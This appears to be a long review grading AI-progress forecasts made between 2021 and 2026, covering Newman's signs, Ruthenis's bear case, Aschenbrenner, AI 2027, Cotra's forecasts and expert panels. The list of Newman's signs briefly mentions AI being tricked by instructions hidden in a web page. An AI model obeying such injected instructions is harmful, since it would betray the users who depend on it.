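Anyone choosing a benchmark as an indicator can avoid Barnett's mistake with fairly little effort, by reading a random sample of the questions and trying the best available model on them. A low record may only mean that nobody has yet trained a strong model for that kind of problem. The share of hard questions also matters. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the Olympiad in which AI won gold gave it little room to show a new ability, because the five problems it solved were no harder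 than ones it could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved.

The bet had a deeper fault that better questions would not have fixed. Barnett believed that AI would do well on benchmarks long before it reshaped the economy, so high scores were likely under his view as well as his opponents'. The Bayes factor for high scores between the two views was therefore close to 1. After the bet went wrong, Barnett moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025. He also moved his date for AI that radically transforms human life from around 2070 to 2047, which was still decades away.

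### Newman's signs of a fast path

Newman tried to choose signs that would distinguish between two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI has changed the economy by 2035 about as much as the smartphone did, or somewhat more. The fast scenario leads to AI that can cost-effectively replace people in over 95% of economic activity, though he struggled to imagine this happening before the end of 2028. If the fast scenario was right, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on "more or less all" of them in 2026.

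Much of the evidence for grading the list comes from Patel, a useful source because he is impressed by AI's progress but still thinks it has large gaps. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects the signs of progress, and *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes the gaps.

- Reasoning gains that spread: half met. AI went from Olympiad gold in 2025 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours in autumn 2026. Newman also wanted gains on tasks without clear right answers. Patel says reasoning models are now useful across many fields, but that AI remains worse than people at almost everything.
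- Work outside the chat window: partly met. Newman's example was drafting a marketing campaign from a company's own files and past results. The best evidence is from software. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.
- Robustness: unclear. An agent that works for hours has to catch many of its own mistakes, so careless errors have probably become less damaging. Newman also wanted AI that is hard to trick, for example with instructions hidden in a web page, and success on long tasks says little about that.
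- Agents in wide use: met among AI developers, less clearly elsewhere. The heaviest tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of AI agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer of 2026, as Patel notes. But Newman was looking for adoption beyond enthusiasts, with AI fitting into a job as a new employee would, and AI researchers are about the most enthusiastic users there are.
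- Long real tasks: mostly met for tasks of several hours. Creative projects lag behind. *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-year check of one forecaster's predictions, found that AI clearly could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired existing game.
- Continued scaling: missed in 2025 and unclear since. Newman hoped for a larger model that was much better on many fronts at once, preferably by the end of 2025. GPT-4.5 was larger but disappointed people, and GPT-5 probably did not start from a much better base model, according to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Companies say too little about their 2026 models to show how much size contributed.
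- Capital spending: met. Among the data listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* is an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months.
- A major breakthrough each year: not met, at least in public. Newman meant a new technique as important as reasoning training, ideally one that lets models keep learning. In late November 2026, Patel still thought they lacked basic learning abilities. A company could have such a technique and be keeping it quiet.

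By Newman's rule, these grades are fairly strong evidence against AGI by about 2028. He allowed that AI's superhuman strengths might make up for one or two weak areas, but more than two are weak here. The grades depend on judgment, though, because most of the signs have no threshold. Fair-minded people could easily disagree, for example, about whether agents are in "widespread" use.

His slow scenario has not held up well either. In it, problems that take a person more than a few hours remain especially difficult for AI, and AI only doubles the speed of AI researchers' work. METR spent three months inside Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, with most of the speedup probably due to AI. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the company seems to be near Newman's limit nine years early. Newman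 thought AI's effect on AI research was the most important sign, and left it off his list only because he doubted that outsiders could see it.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis was more pessimistic about current methods. In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, he predicted that no known way of improving AI would lead to AGI, which puts him close to the stall view. But he also expected continued progress and very useful tools. He thought someone would find a different approach that did lead to AGI, and his rough guess was that this would happen within 5 to 15 years.

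Ruthenis did best on model size. He expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He also saw that OpenAI planned to use the name for a combination of its existing products, not for a model trained with 100 times as much computing as GPT-4. If Redwood Research is right about GPT-5's base model, his forecast about much larger models was never properly tested. But he extended the forecast to GPT-6, predicting subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps". That description is hard to apply to a model family that Patel credits with solving Millennium Prize problems, whatever the reason for the gains.

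Ruthenis was also wrong about long tasks and discoveries, at least in programming and mathematics. He wrote that models were as bad at staying on course as GPT-3.5 had been, and that software agents broke down on complex enough programs. A year later Anthropic's agents had written their compiler of about 100,000 lines. He expected reports of AI making discoveries by itself to turn out misleading or cherry-picked. Some probably were, but OpenAI has since released hundreds of mathematical results, many on questions that had occupied leading researchers for decades.

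The prediction most central to the slow-progress view is still unresolved. Ruthenis said that reasoning training would not "meaningfully generalize" beyond work that is easy to check, but the prediction did not include a threshold for what counts as meaningful. Patel's remarks support both sides, since he finds the models useful in many fields but would not hire one as his video editor.

Ruthenis named one development that could overturn his forecast. If mathematics were "solved", he wrote, he would not know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold. He expected this not to happen. He should have defined "solved", because whether his forecast stands depends on the definition. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees AI starting to automate proof but finds very little evidence that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Mathematics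 is not solved by Ord's standard, so the bear case survives, though weakened. But if solving it means settling problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, Ruthenis's exception applies.

Ruthenis also expected the alternatives to his view to lose nearly all their credibility by the end of 2025. For a while, opinion seemed to be moving his way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how people turned sceptical of early AGI in the second half of 2025, before many experts changed their minds again in early 2026. When a commenter asked what would change his view, Ruthenis pointed to a list of achievements. The commenter objected that an AI able to do those things would practically be AGI already. An indicator like that can settle the argument, but it comes too late to be of much use for planning.

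### Patel and Erdil on the same evidence

Patel changed his forecast on 13 November 2026. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel still thought that models could not learn on the job. He changed his forecast mainly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, and he came to see AI research as similar work. Mathematicians want to understand a problem as well as solve it, but AI companies mainly care whether a new training recipe works. They can measure that by, for example, how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. So AI could become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at most jobs, and then find the methods that make it good at the rest.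 Learning on the job would become one more research problem for AI to work on, so Patel no longer saw the lack of it as strong evidence about when that would happen.

The same results did not persuade Erdil that such a feedback loop is likely soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation published two weeks later, gives his median date for full automation as 2040. That seems earlier than the title of his 2025 interview implied, so he may have moved too, but by much less than Patel. Erdil doubts that progress would explode if AI researchers had only a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data from the real world. Better AI would have to keep finding large improvements from those same resources. He thinks the evidence for this is too thin, and gives it a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

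Mathematics can't settle that point, because a proof needs little besides thought, whereas a new training method has to be tested on chips. For 2027, Erdil forecasts AI that can beat any video game on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Success at either would do little to decide between Erdil and Patel, because someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 would predict much the same. A better test would be whether an AI company still made faster and faster progress after its computing power stopped growing.

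## The case that rapid progress will continue

People who expect rapid progress to continue rely mainly on trends. AI has improved fairly steadily for over a decade, and confident claims about what it would never do have repeatedly proved wrong. Most of these forecasters also expect AI to speed up its own development, but their case does not depend on it. Many have attached dates to their forecasts, so we can grade them as strictly as we grade the sceptics.

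### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the best-known version of the argument. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power behind leading models was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms were worth another half. The two multiply:

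10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

So each year developers could train models as if they had ten times as much computing power as the year before, or 10,000 times as much after four years. Aschenbrenner's own estimate for the four years after GPT-4 was higher, about 100,000 times. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", meaning giving models tools, more time to think and other help in using abilities they already had.

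He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected another increase of the same size by the end of 2027 to bring an equal jump in ability, so he called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by then.

Outsiders can at least estimate the growth in computing power. The comparison with children is much looser because, as Aschenbrenner acknowledged, GPT-4 was better than a student at some things and worse at others. He trusted the trends anyway, partly because people who bet against them had done badly. The economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, gave GPT-3.5 a D on his midterm exam. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. Barnett conceded his own bet against rapid progress that same month.

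Caplan's loss is good evidence that sceptics can be overconfident, but weak evidence of how long the trends will last. Aschenbrenner's projections suggest a limit. By 2030, AI would need about as much electricity as the United States now produces, and four times as many advanced chips as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can now make. He thought American natural gas could power even the largest planned data centres. But computing power could hardly keep growing that fast for long after 2030, so his forecast depends partly on AI reaching expert level before the growth slows.

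Reviewers have found the essay much more accurate on technology than on politics. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, credits Aschenbrenner with seeing how much models would gain from thinking for longer, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to tighten export controls and absorb the leading AI companies into a national project by 2027 or 2028. The government loosened export controls instead, and as of May 2026 it had not started such a project.

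*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked three of eight predictions as on track and one as wrong. The wrong one was that models with freely downloadable weights would fade. Chinese models of this kind were only three to six months behind the best models. The grader relied heavily on Claude to gather the evidence, and a commenter thought this prediction was less clearly wrong than the grade implied. The deadline for the prediction about AI researchers is the end of 2027.

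Aschenbrenner overestimated AI revenue. He extrapolated, "very naively" in his own words, that AI would bring in $100 billion a year at a single large technology company by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leo do* (Harris, 2026), an evaluation that Claude mostly wrote, called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss and put the best figure at $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, but neither did alone.

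### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about the next five years. Kokotajlo wrote down what seemed most likely for 2022, then what would most plausibly follow in 2023, and so on. A story that long is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, and Kokotajlo did not claim otherwise.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) covered the forecast's first three years and graded 19 of 35 predictions as right, nine as partly right and seven as wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine predictions right for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The grades are rough, since the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. Technical predictions did better than social ones, and where Kokotajlo misjudged AI's abilities, he tended to underestimate them.

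Kokotajlo looked back on his predictions in an interview, Collier's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had written that by 2025 the excitement would have shifted from bigger models to running models for longer and combining them into "bureaucracies", which look a lot like today's teams of AI agents. He had also expected useful AI assistants in 2026, with no visible effect yet on economic growth. He thought he had been lucky to get the exact years right.

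He was mostly wrong about propaganda, predicting that AI-driven persuasion and censorship would split the internet into separate political camps. He also expected new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He expected companies to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He thought assistants would play video games with people, but had not worked out how much it would cost for a model to process the images.

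The essay is better evidence for Kokotajlo's judgment than for the trends. He extrapolated the growth in model size, but he predicted the steps from text predictor to chatbot to agent by asking what developers would obviously try next.

### AI 2027

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the essay. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario drew on trends, war games and expert comments. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming, uses its AI systems to speed up research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027.

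The AI Futures Project grades the AI 2027 scenario by its pace. If a change that took six months in the scenario took eight months in reality, the pace would be 75%. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace at about 65%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90% by August. The table's revenue figures for September 2026 come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Annualised revenue is one month's income times twelve.

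| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
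| China's lag, mid-2026 | About six months | About four months by the ECI, probably more in practice |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
| Leading company secure against major criminal groups, mid-2026 | Yes | No |

The pace figure depends a lot on how the project calculates it. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, but averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, because almost half of them were about computing power, where progress was close to schedule. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in the project's central forecast, or 66% of the pace in a curve it had published by mistake. In August, Lifland and colleagues dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the worst misses. Dropping them may account for some of the rise since February.

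Events can also move more slowly than the scenario without being late by the forecasters' own standards. As Todd points out, the scenario described the path they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By the spring, Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, fully automated programming would arrive in mid-2027, before either forecaster's median.

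All this is strong evidence against a stall. It does much less to distinguish rapid from slow progress, because the *AI 2027* scenario had not yet reached its most disputed part, in which AI takes over AI research and progress explodes. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 2025 comment in which Barnett predicted that the scenario would look roughly right until about 2029, although he did not expect the US economy to grow by more than 15% in any year of that period. His slow-progress view and the scenario therefore implied much the same for 2026.

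### Company leaders' deadlines

People who run AI companies have made bolder claims, often defining less carefully what would make them true. Elon Musk's 2024 forecast for the end of 2025 failed. During 2025 he said digital superintelligence would come that year or "next year for sure", so that deadline is the end of this month. His latest forecast is for the end of 2027, which means his deadline has moved back by about a year each year.

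In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Jessica Taylor graded this false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of who did the work. Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it. Anthropic also expected "powerful AI" to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that could match Nobel laureates in most disciplines and work alone for days or weeks. AI has arguably reached that level in mathematics, but "most disciplines" is a far higher standard.

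In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI developer, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, less than a year after the forecast's deadline. McLau wagered nothing, though people sometimes call the forecast a lost bet. A forecaster who says 60% should expect to be wrong 40% of the time, so one miss is weak evidence of overconfidence.

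OpenAI set out to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced in "Research acceleration" that it had met the first goal. That is hard for outsiders to check, because interns vary enormously and OpenAI assessed its own work. The second goal will be just as hard to judge unless the company states beforehand which research the system has to do and with how much human help.

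Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while panels of experts and the public had mostly expected too little progress. He suggests that when leaders promised something in six months, people should have expected it in six to 18 months. That allowance is generous, since tripling the timeframe of Musk's 2024 forecast would mean it could not be judged wrong until 2029.

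### Greenblatt's eight-hour test

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had thought progress in 2025 might be unusually fast. He had said one sign of this would be an AI with a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt accepted that the test had failed and shifted towards expecting slower progress, with time horizons doubling about every 170 days and reaching two weeks of work around the start of 2028.

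At that rate, the longest horizon in February 2026 would have been about five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, with a very wide range whose lower end was 5.3. Models had probably reached an eight-hour horizon about half a year late, and the slower forecast already looked too slow. Greenblatt was right to treat the miss as evidence against very fast progress, but anyone who took it as the start of a plateau would have been badly wrong.

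Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, chose a later date for almost the same milestone. He predicted in 2025 that models would work alone for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By METR's 50% measure, they reached that mark months early. But an employer would probably want a success rate above 50%, and according to Todd, the 80% time horizon had reached only three hours by April.

Other forecasts from that period also predicted too much progress for 2025 and too little for 2026. Todd says this happened because progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a forecast between the old and new trends, which turned out to be too low.

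### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In December 2024, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, overestimated almost every benchmark score for the end of 2025. She also underestimated AI companies' annualised revenue, predicting $17 billion when it reached about $30.5 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. They are unusually useful because she gave a probability or a range for each one and checked them during the year.

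She forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours at the median, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and about 40 hours. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes. The long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours, and she went a little higher in case the recent speedup was real.

Seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it was clearly too low. She based this on results from individual tasks rather than on the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once, though only four reliably. With ten months left in the forecast period, she no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks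 by the end. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if that could be measured.

Cotra doubted that anyone could. METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks, and the idea of a time horizon may stop making sense. A six-month software project is mostly a collection of shorter jobs, unlike an hour spent debugging one failing test. AI that could reliably do two weeks of work might manage much longer projects by dividing them up, although she expected that some would still need a worker who understood the whole. It may therefore never be possible to check her original forecast properly, though she has been confident since March that it was too low.

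Her forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index was easier to grade. The best score in January was 154, and she added about a year of growth at the recent rate to get a median forecast of 169. The AI Futures Project put the score at 161 in August. In November, Epoch AI reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so the best score had risen 20 points, compared with 15 in her median forecast.

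She also forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI would together have annualised revenue of $110 billion in December. Anthropic's $65 billion in September and the roughly $50 billion that Fortune reported for OpenAI at the end of November together already exceed that, though the two companies count sales through partners differently.

The ten tasks cover a wider range of work. Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of five easier tasks by the end of 2026 and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. She graded them as of 13 August in a review for Planned Obsolescence (2026).

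| Area | Easier task (80%) | August | Harder task (20%) | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at the new card game Slay the Spire 2 | Not met |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met, but possible by December |
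| Making games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst ones that sell | Probably met | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as an admired one | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Met | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Met in spirit |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, AI should reach about five of the ten milestones by the end of the year. By a generous count, it had reached four by mid-August. Cotra thought the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. She had two AI models do much of the grading, and their grades differed on the birthday party milestone.

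Mathematics was the furthest ahead. Several AI systems got full marks at the Olympiad in July. Cotra counted the forecast of a journal paper as met in spirit because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her they doubted the agents could explain their research well enough to write the paper alone. The autumn's results have removed any doubt about the mathematics, but the objection about writing still matters if the forecast requires AI to write the paper without help.

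AI progress in games was slightly faster than predicted. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. An earlier Claude model had finished Pokémon Red only the month before, after several months of play. AI agents playing Slay the Spire won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 two levels higher, even with software built specially for the game.

Cotra also gave small probabilities to far more extreme events in 2026. She put a 10% chance on AI automating AI research so fully that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed, and a 5% chance on AI that beats the top human expert in every field. Neither had happened by early December, which barely counts against her view because she thought both were unlikely. She did not conclude that the faster milestones should automatically raise those odds.

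AI was nowhere near able to plan a wedding, which takes months of dealing with caterers, photographers and relatives. Cotra expected its weak reliability and judgment to be a serious problem. Lack of interest probably doesn't explain this failure, because a company that could sell such a service would have good reason to. The birthday party is harder to interpret. AI seemed able to do every part of the work, but Cotra had found no documented case of AI planning a whole party. She suspected that an agent could do it if someone spent enough time and money setting it up, but that this would be more than anyone wants to spend on a child's birthday party.

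## How panels of forecasters did

Panels give a fairer picture of what people expected than individual forecasts do, because everyone answers the same questions in advance and the organisers count all the answers. When people pick out individual forecasts afterwards, they tend to remember the striking hits and misses.

### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the MATH test, set up a forecasting contest in August 2021. About 60 to 70 people on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate forecasts, predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. They expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where they predicted 57% and the best score was 67.5%. Their forecasts were slightly too low for a video test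 and slightly too high for a test that uses images altered to fool the model.

The MATH miss looked worse because the question closed on the day Google published Minerva's score. If it had closed a day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, the same forecast would have looked too high. But the forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, which was about three years too late whichever day the question closed.

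The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament followed in 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the chances they assigned to four results that AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
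| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology, so general doubt about new technology doesn't explain their low forecasts for AI. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual forecasters nor the panel's median forecasts beat a simple rule that continued the current trend.

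### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely the same gold medal was. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more abrupt jumps. After a discussion in November 2021, Christiano published a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky one of 16%, that AI would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

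Yudkowsky and Christiano bet credibility instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. A gold medal would therefore favour Yudkowsky by a Bayes factor of 16/8 = 2, so someone who had trusted them equally should then trust him twice as much. No gold would favour Christiano by only 92/84, or about 1.1. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

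AI's gold at the 2025 Olympiad was a modest win for Yudkowsky, although he, like Christiano, had thought it unlikely. Christiano had given AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at one of these Olympiads, and it solved only the other five. He had said in advance that a gold without the hardest problems would change his mind less. He also agreed that readers could reasonably give the result little weight, since neither man had thought very carefully about the Olympiad.

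### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey. The 2016 round, in which 352 respondents forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay, did well. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) estimated that they had expected AI to reach about nine of the milestones by early 2023, and judged that it had reached ten. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was reached, 0 if not), was 0.19. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Multiplying or dividing all the forecast times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

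In 2022 Grace asked a mostly new group the same questions, with very different results. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived earlier than this group expected and none that arrived later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

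Alexander suspects that many researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. Between the two surveys, the expected date for the typical milestone moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky that progress matched the number of years it chose. Small changes in wording also made a large difference. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for machines that could do every occupation it was 2138.

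The worst miss was about mathematics. In December 2024, Grace asked over 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Many of the researchers may have meant little more by "2054" than "very hard, though not impossible".

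### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It includes 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Aigazine, a news site, reported their figure for 2030 as 20%.

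The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel gave. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update to the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Those corrections may explain some of the later rise, but AI had passed Todd's forecast before they were made.

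In late 2025 LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than expected. A reader pointed out that the section then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, about three more than the median expert expected for 2026.

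The forecasts for time horizons soon looked low too. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The record at the time was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was just above the public's median and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

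### The forecasts for 2025

The 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest around the start of 2025 did much better. AI Digest is a project that explains AI progress to the public. Epoch AI helped score the answers a year later.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
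| SWE-bench Verified: software repair | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

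The median forecasts were close to the actual results on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little less close on SWE-bench Verified, and well below them on the other two benchmarks. The group also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which OpenAI did.

The near-perfect FrontierMath median was partly an accident. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. These errors largely cancelled out in the combined median.

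### Why the records differ

Todd found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. This was most true of superforecasters and the public, and somewhat less true of experts. The AI Digest results seem to contradict this mostly because a different mix of people answered.

AI Digest recruited forecasters mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their FrontierMath forecasts are almost directly comparable with LEAP's. AI Digest's forecasters expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Months later, most LEAP panelists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026, even though they had more information and were forecasting a date a year later. The people who Todd says underestimated AI were mostly a different, more cautious group than AI Digest's forecasters.

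How far ahead a forecast looks also matters, though less reliably. The AI Digest group was forecasting one year ahead, and the researchers who answered "2054" were forecasting three decades ahead. But a short deadline helps only if no big jump in AI capability comes before it. The forecasts in Steinhardt's contest covered less than a year and still missed badly, and by early May 2026 AI had almost reached the time horizon that LEAP's experts expected for the end of the year.

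Accuracy also depended on the subject of the question. Even the AI Digest group, which was about as bullish as any panel, underestimated revenue by almost half. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. But most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. The AI Digest group overestimated public concern. "Almost everyone expected too little" is therefore a fair summary for capabilities and revenue, but not for AI's effects on society. Being right about the economy took less skill, because a forecast of no change over a year or two is usually right.

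### What past errors justify

Forecasters who keep missing in the same direction can correct for it in their next forecast, and sometimes this works. After the 2022 results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters adjusted too little. Their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and GPT-4 reached about 86%.

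Todd also says his forecasts improved once he realized that he had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, rather than one from 10% to 20%. As long as scores grow by a steady multiple, anyone who adds a fixed number of points to a low score each year will keep predicting too little progress. Correcting that mistake is better than adding an arbitrary amount for optimism, because the forecaster can also see when to stop expecting such growth. A score of 60% cannot double, and on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was already 72%, the AI Digest group expected too much progress.

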